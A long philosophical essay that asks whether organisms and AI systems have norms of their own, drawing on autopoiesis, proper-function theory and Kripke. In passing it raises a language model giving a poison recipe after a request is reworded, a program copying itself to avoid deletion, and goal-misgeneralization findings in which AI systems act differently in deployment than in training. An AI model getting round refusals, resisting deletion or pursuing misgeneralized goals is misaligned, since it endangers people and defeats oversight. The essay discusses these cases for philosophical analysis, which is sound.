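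In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms in similar terms. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products keep regenerating the network and also mark it off from its surroundings. In a cell, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane stops the ingredients of metabolism from drifting apart. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, gives a minimal example with three reactions:

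A → B + W  
B → C + M  
C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that joins the membrane. Each turn of the cycle uses one A and one F and produces two A's, so the network makes more of the A it needs, as well as its own membrane.

Maturana and Varela at first denied that such systems have purposes. An observer may say that the membrane is there to hold the cell together, but they thought this purpose belonged to the observer's description and played no part in how the cell works. *Living systems* describes their attitude as strict naturalism, the view that natural events, including those in living things, happen without goals.

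Varela later changed his position. He and Weber argue that a system that produces itself has its own purpose, to maintain its identity, and that this purpose gives its surroundings meaning for it. Sucrose, for example, is food only for something that needs it, such as a bacterium that metabolizes it. This idea became central to *enactivism*, an approach that traces the mind back to the activity by which organisms keep themselves going.

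They also rely on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we know what purpose is because we are alive and feel the wish to go on living. He thought we can therefore recognise purpose in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. Critics call this anthropomorphism, and people do see purposes even in moving triangles. But the rest of the argument does not depend on his claim.

### How self-production is meant to yield norms

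The argument starts from decay. The enzymes in *E. coli* break down, and the cell would fall apart if it stopped making new ones. This makes it precarious, unlike a rock, which can go on existing without doing anything. The cell can keep replacing its parts only under certain conditions, such as a supply of sugar and a tolerable temperature, and these conditions define its viability. It can affect whether they hold by swimming towards sugar or away from it, so some of its behaviour helps to keep it in existence and some does not. This difference gives us a standard for judging its behaviour that depends on how the cell works, not on what anybody wants from it.

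It is less clear how much this standard requires. In the original theory of autopoiesis, the only norms were prohibitions, so a cell could do anything that did not destroy it. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether Weber and Varela go beyond this. If they do not, then by their standard a starving cell is doing as well as a thriving one until it dies.

Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to fill this gap in 2005 by adding *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect, at least in some circumstances, when its state is approaching the limits of its viability, and it acts to slow or reverse the change. Two cells might survive a cold night, one because its chemistry tolerates cold and the other because it detects the cold and makes protective proteins. Both are autopoietic, but only the second is adaptive, so things can go badly for it before it dies, and it can respond.

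Barandiaran and Moreno add that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the metabolism it serves. The signalling network that steers *E. coli*, for example, responds to a change in sugar long before the change could affect the cell's growth. The decoupling also makes mistakes possible. *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals that resemble sugars but that it cannot digest. Its sensors and flagella are then working as usual, but the swimming does not feed it.

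Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, agree with critics that autopoietic theory is too abstract to explain everything it aims to. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and others have developed a more specific condition, *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being used up in it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Over time, the enzyme breaks down, and the cell needs other constraints to make a new one. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other and helps maintain at least one other.

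These theorists use closure to define a part's function as its contribution to maintaining the organisation that maintains it. They can then answer Searle's argument that the heart's function would be to thump if we valued thumping. Pumping blood delivers oxygen to the whole body, including the heart muscle, so it helps explain why the heart still exists. The thumping noise doesn't help explain this, even if people value it. Searle could reply that this is a causal difference and that we are the ones who call one of the effects a function, but the choice of pumping over thumping is no longer arbitrary.

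### Putting numbers on viability

The 2009 definition of agency says that an agent regulates its interactions by norms that come from its own viability. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, built a simulated cell to make this precise. Let *A* be the concentration of everything that makes up the cell's metabolism, and *F* the concentration of food. With their values for the reaction rates, *A* changes at the rate

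dA/dt = 0.5·F·A² − 0.075·A³ − A

The first term is growth, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. When *F* is 1.4, gains and losses balance at *A* ≈ 1.76 and *A* ≈ 7.57. If a cell's *A* starts above 1.76, it settles at 7.57, and if it starts below 1.76, it falls to zero. When *F* is below about 1.1, every cell eventually dies, whatever its starting *A*.

Suppose one cell has *A* = 3 and another has *A* = 1. The equation gives these rates of change:

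| Food (*F*) | Cell with *A* = 3 | Cell with *A* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.525 | −0.575 |
| 1.2 | +0.375 | −0.475 |
| 2.2 | +4.875 | +0.025 |

At *F* = 1.0 both cells are alive but dying. Swimming to a place where *F* is 1.2 saves the first cell but not the second, which needs almost twice as much food to recover. What a cell has to do therefore depends on its own state as well as its surroundings, and nobody had to write this requirement into the model as a rule.

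Barandiaran and Egbert turn these requirements into a *normative field*. For every state in which the cell is dying but could still recover, the field gives the slowest steady increase in food that would save it in time. A depleted cell needs a faster increase than a well-stocked one. They then let the cell swim towards food as *E. coli* does. Its behaviour counts as following the norm if the changes in food it brings about correlate positively with the field.

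Barandiaran later used the field to separate three ways behaviour can go wrong. A cell may swim towards food but too slowly, swim at random or in the wrong direction, or fail to swim when it needs to. Earlier work by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio treated having a function as all or nothing and explained malfunction by a second layer of regulatory norms. Barandiaran objects that most biological regulation is gradual, as when a heart speeds up or slows down, and that one set of graded norms is enough. A cell may also have no safe state to return to. If eating too much would make it burst, it may have to alternate between eating and fasting all its life.

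The model shows how demands follow from a metabolism, but not that they are norms. A fire also has a tipping point. A large fire in damp wood dries out its own fuel and keeps burning, while a small one goes out, and an equation similar to the model's could describe this. Barandiaran and Egbert can say what changes a fire "needs" as easily as what changes a cell needs. So we can use the mathematics to work out what a system's norms are only once we have some other reason to think it has any.

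Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert approached survival through information in *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-Equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018). They ask how much worse a system would do at staying in existence if we scrambled what its state tells us about its surroundings and left everything else alone. If V measures how well the system has maintained itself after a chosen time, the value of its information is

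ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

They propose low entropy for V, since a living cell keeps to a tiny fraction of the arrangements its molecules could take. The chance of survival is a simpler V for an example. Suppose that food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and the cell's internal state always matches the side with the food. The cell swims to that side, and it survives if it finds the food and dies otherwise. If its internal state were no longer correlated with the food's location, its chance of survival would fall from 1 to 0.5, so the value of the information is 0.5.

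Suppose the cell also contains a pigment whose state matches the colour of the light but makes no difference to the cell's survival. The cell then carries two bits of information about its surroundings, but only the bit about food counts as meaningful. This distinction does not depend on what an observer finds interesting, but it does depend on when we check whether the cell is alive. After one minute, a cell with the information about food and a cell without it may both be alive, and after a year both may be dead. At either time, even the information about food would seem worthless.

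### Criteria that researchers could test

In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson turn closure into a research programme. Each of their four conditions comes with a characteristic way of falling short, which the examples here illustrate:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it depends on | A whirlpool, whose order depends on constraints it does not make |
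| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl |
| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen | A thermostat, which corrects errors in a variable that somebody else chose |
| Open-endedness | Remakes the variables and norms that define its future viability | A program that tunes its settings within a fixed range |

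To test for closure, researchers first state which activity they want to explain and where they think the system's boundary lies. They map which parts help maintain which others, disable a part, and see whether the activity fails and whether the system restores the part on its own. Then they repeat the tests with other boundaries and timescales, because a result that holds for only one choice is weak evidence.

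López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest an index for the parts that link signals to their effects, such as the receptors and molecular machinery in a cell. They weight each part by how much the system's viability depends on it. The index is the share of the total weight held by working parts that the system itself maintains. If three working parts have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the system maintains all of them, the index is 1. If a host organism supplies the part with weight 5, as a host cell supplies the machinery that reads a virus's genes, the index falls to 0.5. Because a single number can hide a lot of detail, they recommend reporting the evidence for each part separately.

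Nobody has yet carried out this programme in full, and López-Díaz and Gershenson present their measures as a starting point. The programme's main advantage over earlier versions of the theory is that a claim of closure could turn out to be false.

### Is persisting a standard or only an effect?

Barandiaran says that a snow crystal can exist only below freezing, but does nothing wrong when it melts. So a condition that something must meet to exist is not by itself a norm. Enactivists answer that the crystal does nothing about the temperature, whereas a hungry bacterium changes its behaviour. They can add that the bacterium exists only because its earlier activity kept it going.

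This shows that viability *governs* an adaptive organism in the sense that a thermostat's setting governs a thermostat. The norm is also more plausibly the organism's own than the setting is the thermostat's, because it comes from the organism's need to rebuild itself. It does not follow that the bacterium *ought* to survive or that anybody has a reason to help it, but the account doesn't have to show either, because norms in the modest sense need not give anybody reasons. A critic who thinks that real norms always provide reasons will not accept that bacteria have norms.

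Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo think we can do without norms here. They argue that dispositions can explain some living processes better than norms can, just as salt's disposition to dissolve in water explains why it dissolves. They also draw on Wittgenstein to argue that attributing norms to agents outside a society is paradoxical. One such worry is that if a creature sets its own norms, nothing distinguishes following them from only seeming to follow them.

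The bacterium that swims towards an indigestible chemical is a partial answer, because the bacterium does not set the standard it fails to meet. Its disposition to swim that way explains what it does, but we need facts about its metabolism to explain why this is a mistake. A defender of dispositions can still say that "mistake" is our word for behaviour that does not feed it. *Living systems* likewise concludes that interactions between organisms and their environments do not justify the enactivists' talk of purposes.

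### Flames, bees and tumours

If self-maintenance produces norms, it may produce them in too many systems. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and a hurricane draws in the warm, moist air that drives it. Barandiaran excludes tornadoes and similar systems because they lack closure of constraints. The flame depends on a wick and a supply of wax that it does not make.

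Hurricanes are harder to exclude. The circulating wind arguably channels the airflow that sustains it, which would make it a constraint that helps to maintain itself. Closure requires several constraints that maintain one another, which leaves the question of why several should give rise to norms if one does not. The reason may be that one part of a cell can fail while the others carry on. If an enzyme stops working, what the other parts need from it determines what it should have been doing. A hurricane weakens as a whole and has no part that can fail separately. On this answer, a chemical network with only two or three mutually dependent catalysts would already have very simple norms, which some people will find hard to believe.

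Some organisms destroy themselves in the course of what looks like normal behaviour. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Some bacteria kill themselves when a virus infects them, which stops the virus from spreading to their neighbours. If an organism's basic norm is to keep itself going, the bee and the bacteria have failed, yet both seem to be doing what such organisms should do.

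Mojica, in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, proposes to solve this problem by separating the agent from the source of the standard. The agent must have its own point of view, as self-producing systems do, but the standard comes from a self-maintaining system that its behaviour belongs to, which may be larger than the agent. The bee's sting can therefore succeed by the colony's standard, but this standard is no longer the bee's own in the sense that Weber and Varela intended. Eubelen goes further and argues from four real-life cases that autonomous behaviour can violate both self-maintenance and closure. Eubelen would base autonomy on activities that establish norms across many settings instead of on an identity that the agent has to preserve. This account also fits people who fast for a cause, but it gives up the simple explanation of where norms come from. Many biologists would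 explain the sting by natural selection, which makes the norm depend on history instead of present organisation.

The bee example also raises the question of who decides which organisation is the one to be maintained. A tumour cell may keep itself going very well while it kills the patient. Its growth can be good for the tumour and bad for the patient without contradiction, since these are different systems and the theorist only chooses which of them to ask about.

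The theorist's choices matter more when we ask what counts as the same organisation continuing. A caterpillar loses most of its structure when it becomes a butterfly, so it counts as growing up rather than ceasing to exist only if we describe its organisation loosely enough. Even the simulated cell requires such a choice. It counts as dead when *A* reaches zero, though Barandiaran admits that a real cell would probably die well before that. Biology can settle many of these questions, because processes past a point of no return do not restart, whatever we call them. It helps less with gradual changes that the system survives in some form.

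### Enactive verdicts on current AI

Enactivists mostly deny that today's AI systems have norms of their own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria it uses come from the system itself. They think supervised learning, in which people label the correct answers, fails on both counts. They say the same of language models, which learn from human text and, in their view, cannot judge their own outputs without an external signal.

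The second part of this verdict is more secure than the first. Language models now often find and correct errors in a draft before they answer, but even a model that checks a proof line by line gets its standard of proof from people. Rafiee and Sutton see reinforcement learning as closer to the enactive picture because the program acts, receives feedback and adapts, though they say important elements remain absent or weak. For example, losing a game did not threaten AlphaZero's existence.

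Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply the three conditions of the 2009 definition to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They argue that a language model lacks individuality because its own activity neither produced it nor directly affects it, and lacks normativity because it does not generate its own goals. They also argue that it is only partly the source of its interactions, because it waits for somebody to write to it. They call ChatGPT a linguistic automaton, "a library-that-talks". The third objection has less force for language models run as agents, which may continue acting long after a single instruction. The other two objections still apply, because a long-running agent usually has no part in maintaining its hardware or its weights.

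Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has even basic agency. They contrast a bacterium, which continually adjusts to its environment to survive, with machine learning systems that pursue objectives set in advance and cannot adapt to new contexts. Adaptability is a poor basis for this contrast, because a language model can change how it works in response to an unfamiliar request, while a bacterium has a small repertoire that its genes largely fix. The better part of their argument is that the bacterium's adjustments keep it alive and the model's do not.

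By this standard, the model that supplies a poison recipe after somebody rewords the request has not violated a norm of its own, because neither refusing nor complying helps to sustain it. Even a program that copied itself to avoid deletion would not clearly have norms of its own. It would act to persist, but it would also persist without acting unless somebody deleted it.

### Machines with something to lose

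Engineers can give a machine internal needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, describes designs that monitor variables such as charge, temperature and mechanical strain, each with a preferred range. A cost *c* rises as the variables leave their ranges, and the machine learns from the reward

r = r(task) − λ·c

where λ sets how much the internal needs count. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at the task from making up for internal breakdown. With simple subtraction, that depends on the numbers. Suppose a delivery robot has a cost of 1 for every percentage point by which its charge is below 20%, and a delivery worth 8 would leave it with 10%. If λ is 0.5, the delivery earns 8 − 5 = 3 and is worth making. If λ is 1, it earns 8 − 10 = −2, and the robot does better to stay put.

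The designer decides how much the battery matters by choosing λ. The robot regulates itself, and a flat battery will stop it. But a flat battery doesn't make its motors and circuits start to fall apart, and anybody can recharge it. Candia-Rivera accepts that such machines have no "existential concern" and uses "meaning" only in an engineering sense.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a software agent that must pay to continue. The agent is a neural network with 416 weights that runs on a test version of the Solana blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). A secret key determines all its weights, and the ledger rejects any update from a network whose weights do not match. In one extension, the agent pays a fee for each update, and Suzuki counts it as "alive" only while its key is valid, its history is advancing and its balance is above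 zero. A continuous run with these fees lasted 168 updates.

This is a closer imitation of metabolism than a penalty for low charge, because running out of money stops the agent. But the experiment covers only spending, and the designer wrote the rule that makes an empty account fatal. An operator can still halt or seize the agent. In the main test, which lasted 2.36 days, the host computer had to resume it twice. Since the key determines the weights, anyone with the key can recalculate them. The agent's equivalent of a body doesn't decay, so the agent doesn't survive by rebuilding itself.

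Some earlier projects tried to supply the missing income. Suzuki cites a program by Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami on the Ethereum blockchain that paid for copies of itself by selling digital tokens of its evolving form, so people's purchases determined which versions spread. The program depended on its customers and on the computers that ran the blockchain. That alone would not disqualify it, since parasites depend on hosts and kittens on their mothers. Whether it qualifies depends on the extent to which it also maintained the things it depended on, and income is only one of them.

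Those who base norms on metabolism doubt that any accounting system could be enough. For Jonas, an organism has to keep exchanging its matter to remain the same organism, so it cannot stop. Weber and Varela build on this, and Barandiaran and Moreno also trace purpose and function to a basic metabolic organisation. People can pause a program and restart it without loss, but this is weaker support for the metabolic view, because laboratories also freeze *E. coli* for years and revive it, and we do not usually conclude that it had no needs before it was frozen. A stronger argument is that a running cell continually rebuilds the parts that do the rebuilding, and no existing software does this for the machines it runs on.

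Others take that as a description of present technology, not a limit. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that closure does not depend on any particular material, so a synthetic, non-living system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints and had corresponding norms of viability and anticipation. A robot factory that mined its materials and replaced its own worn-out machines and controllers might come close.

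Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* uses the 2009 definition to argue that enactivism can recognise agency in systems that combine people and machines. A company made up of engineers, data centres and a language model may already keep itself going, since its staff replace failed chips and its revenue pays for the replacements. If the model supplied a poison recipe, that could then be bad for the company, which might lose its customers or its licence. But the norm against supplying the recipe would belong to the company, and the model would be one of the parts that had malfunctioned.

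## Norms that come from design, selection or training

An adding machine can break down, even though it does nothing to keep itself in existence. If breaking down means failing by a standard, that standard must come from something other than self-maintenance, most obviously the purpose for which somebody built the machine. Some philosophers extend this idea to hearts and neural networks by arguing that natural selection and training can also give things purposes.

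### Why a machine's physical make-up is not enough

Suppose an adding machine gives the right total up to 9,999, but a worn gear then jams, so the display stays at 9,999 for anything larger. Its outputs fit both faulty addition and correct "capped addition", in which every total above 9,999 comes out as 9,999. If a mechanic oils the gear and 7,000 + 5,000 now gives 12,000, whether the mechanic has repaired the machine or broken it depends on which of the two functions it is supposed to compute.

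Saul Kripke argued against the theory that minds are to brains as programs are to computers in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out from a transcript. On that theory, people multiply by running a program for multiplication. But no brain or machine has room for every number, and all of them sometimes go wrong, so their outputs never fully match multiplication. The outputs anyone will ever see fit equally well with "nultiplication", a function that gives the ordinary product until the numbers become astronomically large and zero after that.

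Kripke argues that "going wrong" is not a physical property, so we cannot establish that the machine is an adder by saying that it would give the right totals if nothing went wrong. We can use physics to determine that two gear teeth have locked together, but whether this is a fault depends on which program we take the machine to be running. Chalmers's stricter test for running a program does not settle which program that is, because people who call the machine an adder and people who call it a capped adder can agree about everything it would do, whether or not it is oiled.

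*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid the objection without circularity. The account would then identify which function the machine computes, but that function might still be the wrong one. Burgess considers another reply, based on David Lewis's idea that some distinctions are more natural than others. On this reply, if addition is more natural than capped addition, the machine is an adder. Burgess finds this hard to believe, and it also gives the wrong result for a parking meter whose makers wanted it to stop adding at two hours.

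The parking meter's makers determine what it is supposed to do. Kripke accepts this for manufactured machines and contrasts them with a machine that fell from the sky. But nobody designed the human brain, so we cannot appeal to a designer to explain why a person who gives the wrong total has made a mistake. When Kripke discusses people, he appeals to a community instead, a view he presents as Wittgenstein's.

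### Proper functions and learned control

Ruth Millikan looks for the standard in history. Very roughly, Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds that a thing has a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that performed the function, and it exists partly because they performed it.
- Something that had the function itself produced the thing as a means of performing it.

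Hearts have the function of pumping blood because they descend from hearts whose pumping helped animals survive and reproduce. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, because disease does not change its ancestry. An adding machine gets its function from the people who made it to do sums, so it has failed when it jams. An account based only on what things can do now has trouble with such cases. Robert Cummins, for instance, defines a part's function by what it can contribute to a larger system, which makes it hard to explain why a can opener that cannot open cans still has the function of opening them.

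Burgess doubts that natural selection can supply purposes. On his reading of Darwin, the heart pumps blood but is not *for* pumping blood. Millikan can reply that her definition is a theory of what purposes are, as "H₂O" is a theory of what water is, so it need not match what people have in mind when they use the word "purpose". Still, not everything that persists because of its effects has a purpose. In an example from Christopher Boorse, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function.

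Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers Kripke directly. A male hoverfly chases passing females by turning through an angle that depends on where the target is and how fast it is crossing his field of view:

turn = angle of target − (angular velocity ÷ 10) ± 180°

If a target is straight ahead of a male hoverfly and crossing to the right at 600° per second, he turns 0 − 60 + 180 = 120° to the right, which puts him on course to intercept it. He almost certainly does not represent the rule that gives this angle. According to Millikan, he has a biological purpose to follow the rule because his ancestors caught females by following it. He can fail to follow it if his wing muscles cramp, and he can follow it perfectly while chasing a pebble instead of a female.

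A sceptic can invent a "quoverfly" rule that differs from the hoverfly rule only at a speed no hoverfly has ever met. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Millikan's reply that matching the quoverfly rule is not what made past hoverflies succeed. Similarly, if earlier adding machines sold well because their totals were right, a cap that nobody ever reached played no part in their success. This reply is better than an appeal to simplicity because it depends on what caused the success. But it works only if the rival rule adds something that made no difference in the past. If two features always occurred together, both may seem to explain the success.

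Fred Dretske based norms on learning instead of ancestry. Suppose a bird tries pecking at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a particular state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking. Dretske counts the learned pecking as an action because the state's correlation with red pellets partly explains why the bird learned to peck in that state. The state now represents red pellets, so it is in error if a red button triggers it.

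Dennett asked why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning. Without the learning requirement, a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. These cases are a reason to add some further requirement, but they do not explain why learning should make a norm more the system's own.

### What designers and users want

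If an artefact's purpose comes from people, perhaps an AI system's goals do too. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense, but argues that their ultimate goals belong to the people who design and approve them. Popa gives the example of a program that monitors people's mental health and is designed to err towards overestimating the risk of self-harm. That bias makes sense only because the designers want to encourage people to seek help. The program may set sub-goals of its own, such as working out which remarks are warning signs, but these serve the designers' goal. Popa concludes that people remain responsible when such a program fails.

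*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) extends this approach to parts that nobody designed. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something, and a part's function is whatever it does to help the system serve that purpose, even if engineers don't understand the part. Roman concrete, for example, resists seawater because certain minerals in it form tough, plate-like crystals. The Romans knew nothing about these crystals, but on this account forming them was still the minerals' function. Similarly, part of a neural network could have the function of detecting sarcasm even if no engineer knew it did so, and regardless of what the network's training originally rewarded.

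Deployment functions suit engineers, who usually want to know whether a system will do its present job. But one system can easily have several. When the language model supplies the poison recipe, it performs the function its user gave it and fails at the one its developer gave it, and neither standard is more the model's own than the other.

Functions of this kind depend on people, as money does. But someone who finds the adding machine in an attic and thinks it is a cash box is still mistaken about what it is for.

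### Whether training can give a system goals

Like natural selection, training keeps the features of a system that have good effects and changes those that do not. But it is not obviously a source of functions, since a network that adjusts its weights does not reproduce. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses a theory by Justin Garson that does not require reproduction. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, but argues that only some kinds of learning produce goals, which belong to whole systems.

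AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by supervised learning on labelled pictures. It meets Dretske's conditions, since training connected the activity patterns that occurred with pictures of pandas to the answer "panda". But Butlin does not think it pursues anything. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

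In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program's actions affect the situations it meets later, and it learns from rewards that may come long afterwards. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the error

R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, γ makes later rewards count for less, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

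Suppose a program in a maze can turn left for an immediate reward of 1, which ends the game, or turn right for no reward and then open a door for a reward of 10. All its estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half the error. The first time it opens the door, the estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it turns right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25. Turning left can never be worth more than 1, so from then on the program turns right because doing so lets it open the door.

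Butlin counts a system as an agent if it produces outputs selectively as a result of learning, and that learning is sensitive to what the outputs lead to. Programs that plan a route from a map supplied by the programmer do not qualify, because they have not learned. Programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best generally do not qualify either, because pulling one lever does not change what the levers will do next.

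Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents, since their predictions in training do not affect what they read next. Many models also undergo reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of their answers. If we treat a whole answer as one output, this resembles the slot machines, because the answer does not affect the next prompt. If we treat each word as an output, earlier words change what the model reads before it picks later ones, and the rating rewards the whole sequence. So whether this training makes the model an agent depends on what we treat as one output, a choice that Abel and colleagues would count as part of the frame. The choice matters less for models trained on long tasks, where a command the model runs changes the files it works with next.

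Researchers also disagree about whether such training gives a model norms concerning the world or only concerning text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this depends on whether training selected the model's internal states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour, and that attaching a robot body is not enough. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that language models borrow their connection to the world from human raters. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World* similarly concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. If the critics are right, training can give a model the norm of avoiding what raters regard as harmful, but not the norm of avoiding harm, and the two norms would rule out different actions whenever the raters were wrong.

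### Swampman and the identical networks

If a system's norms come from its history, a system without a history has none. In 1987 Davidson imagined a chance event in a swamp creating a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. This "Swampman" walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, but evolution did not shape his heart and he has never learned anything.

Millikan accepts that the heart of such a replica would have no purpose, and compares it to fool's gold. She adds that nothing so complex has ever arisen by accident, so in practice a thing's present organisation is a reliable sign of its history. Butlin also accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. This is hard to believe if Swampman is looking for a glass of water and walks into the wrong room. He seems to have made a mistake by his own standards, and learning how he came to exist would not change that.

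*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Nicholas Shea's looser theory as a response. On Shea's theory, a part can also acquire a function by helping an organism persist, so Swampman's heart could soon have one. But this depends on self-maintenance, so it would not give functions to the parts of a network that does nothing to maintain itself.

The Swampman problem is less far-fetched for software. Butlin considers a network trained by supervised learning to imitate a reinforcement learner. The two behave alike, but Butlin counts only the reinforcement learner as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to the consequences of actions. A copy of a trained network is not a Swampman, because it inherits the original's history.

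We can also suppose that the two networks end up with the same weights and that engineers then stop both from learning. In an unfamiliar maze, both turn into a dead end. On Butlin's view, the reinforcement learner has failed to reach its goal. The imitator has no goal, and by the standard of its training it has succeeded, because it did what the other network did. Under Millikan's definition, the imitator might have a goal too, though no test of the networks themselves could settle whether it does. Its habits are arguably copies of habits that exist because they earned rewards.

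Two systems can differ in their norms even if they differ only in their history, as a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery. But having a norm is different from being governed by one. A norm that governs a system explains its corrections as well as its habits. Reward helps to shape a reinforcement learner's weights, but once the weights are fixed, changing the reward would have no effect, and running into a dead end causes no further learning. Butlin still counts the frozen network as an agent because of how it came to act as it does, but its goal is then a fact about its past and no longer corrects its behaviour.

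### The coin at the end of the level

Even a complete history may fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a well-known example, in which a network was trained to play CoinRun, a video game where a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

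The network had two parts: an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's learning. The presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest beside the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the character reached it, the actor kept going right and passed through, even though the critic's estimate fell. So there are three candidates for the network's goal:

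| Where we look | Candidate goal | Running past the coin and through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the reward | Get the coin | Failure |
| What the critic scores highly | Be at the wall | Failure |
| What the actor does | Move right | Success |

A follower of Millikan can argue that the system is supposed to touch the coin. Moving right earned rewards only because the coin was there, so touching the coin explains why training kept the habit. Dretske's approach supports the opposite conclusion, because the internal states that came to control the character's movements seem to have carried information about the route and not about the coin. Defenders of historical theories therefore need to specify which part of a system's history determines its norms.

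In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This case is even harder to judge because the rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line, so nothing in the training history shows which feature mattered. They say the choice is a failure *if* the network was meant to collect lines, so whether it failed depends on what its designers wanted.

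A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard network got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline, and attributed the small difference to a better ability to avoid monsters and lava, not to any tendency to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues had already seen a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere.

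*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which training can produce a system with the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse scores between 0 and 1 for finding cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other levels, or at most 0.01 on average. If training can stop once the average score is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can produce this mouse, which will do badly where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

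They propose training against an adversary that picks the levels where the mouse falls furthest short of the score it could have achieved. If the corner-seeking mouse falls short by 0.8 when the cheese is elsewhere, the adversary will keep choosing those levels, and training cannot stop until the shortfall is below 0.02. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, but they still sometimes produced the wrong goal. The proof assumes that developers can train in the situations that separate the two goals and can reward the right behaviour there. It does not cover distinctions that never come up in training, such as the one between yellow things and lines.

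The same ambiguity affects the language model. If its training included few disguised harmful requests, refusing requests with certain wordings may have earned almost as much reward as refusing to help with harm. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting what motivates AI systems, argues that systems with different motives can behave almost identically in training but very differently in deployment.

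### Whose norms history supplies

A system's history can give rise to norms without an observer. Hoverflies that followed the turning rule had more descendants than those that did not, and this would be true even if nobody had studied them. Training histories involve people, but they are just as fixed once they have happened. History also rules out many of the goals that fit a system's behaviour equally well, including capped addition, but sometimes more than one remains.

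Whether these norms belong to the system is more doubtful. Langosco and colleagues compare their networks to people, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care more about things like food and love. Someone who decides not to have children may be acting against what evolution selected for, but has not failed by their own standard. If natural selection does not determine people's own norms, it is unclear why a reward should determine a network's. Millikan would trace the decision not to have children to evolved capacities, but that explains how people can have purposes and does not make reproduction one of them.

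Popa's contrast between animals and machines has a similar weakness. Popa attributes the goals of survival and reproduction to animals and contrasts them with goals that designers set, but an animal did not choose what evolution selected for any more than a program chose its reward. An outside origin cannot be enough to stop a norm from being an agent's own, because people get many of their norms from parents and teachers. A child who learned to be honest because a parent praised it may come to be honest when nobody is there to praise it, and may even criticise the parent for lying. The norm then belongs to the child because of what the child now does with it, however the child acquired it.

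## Norms that come from governing oneself

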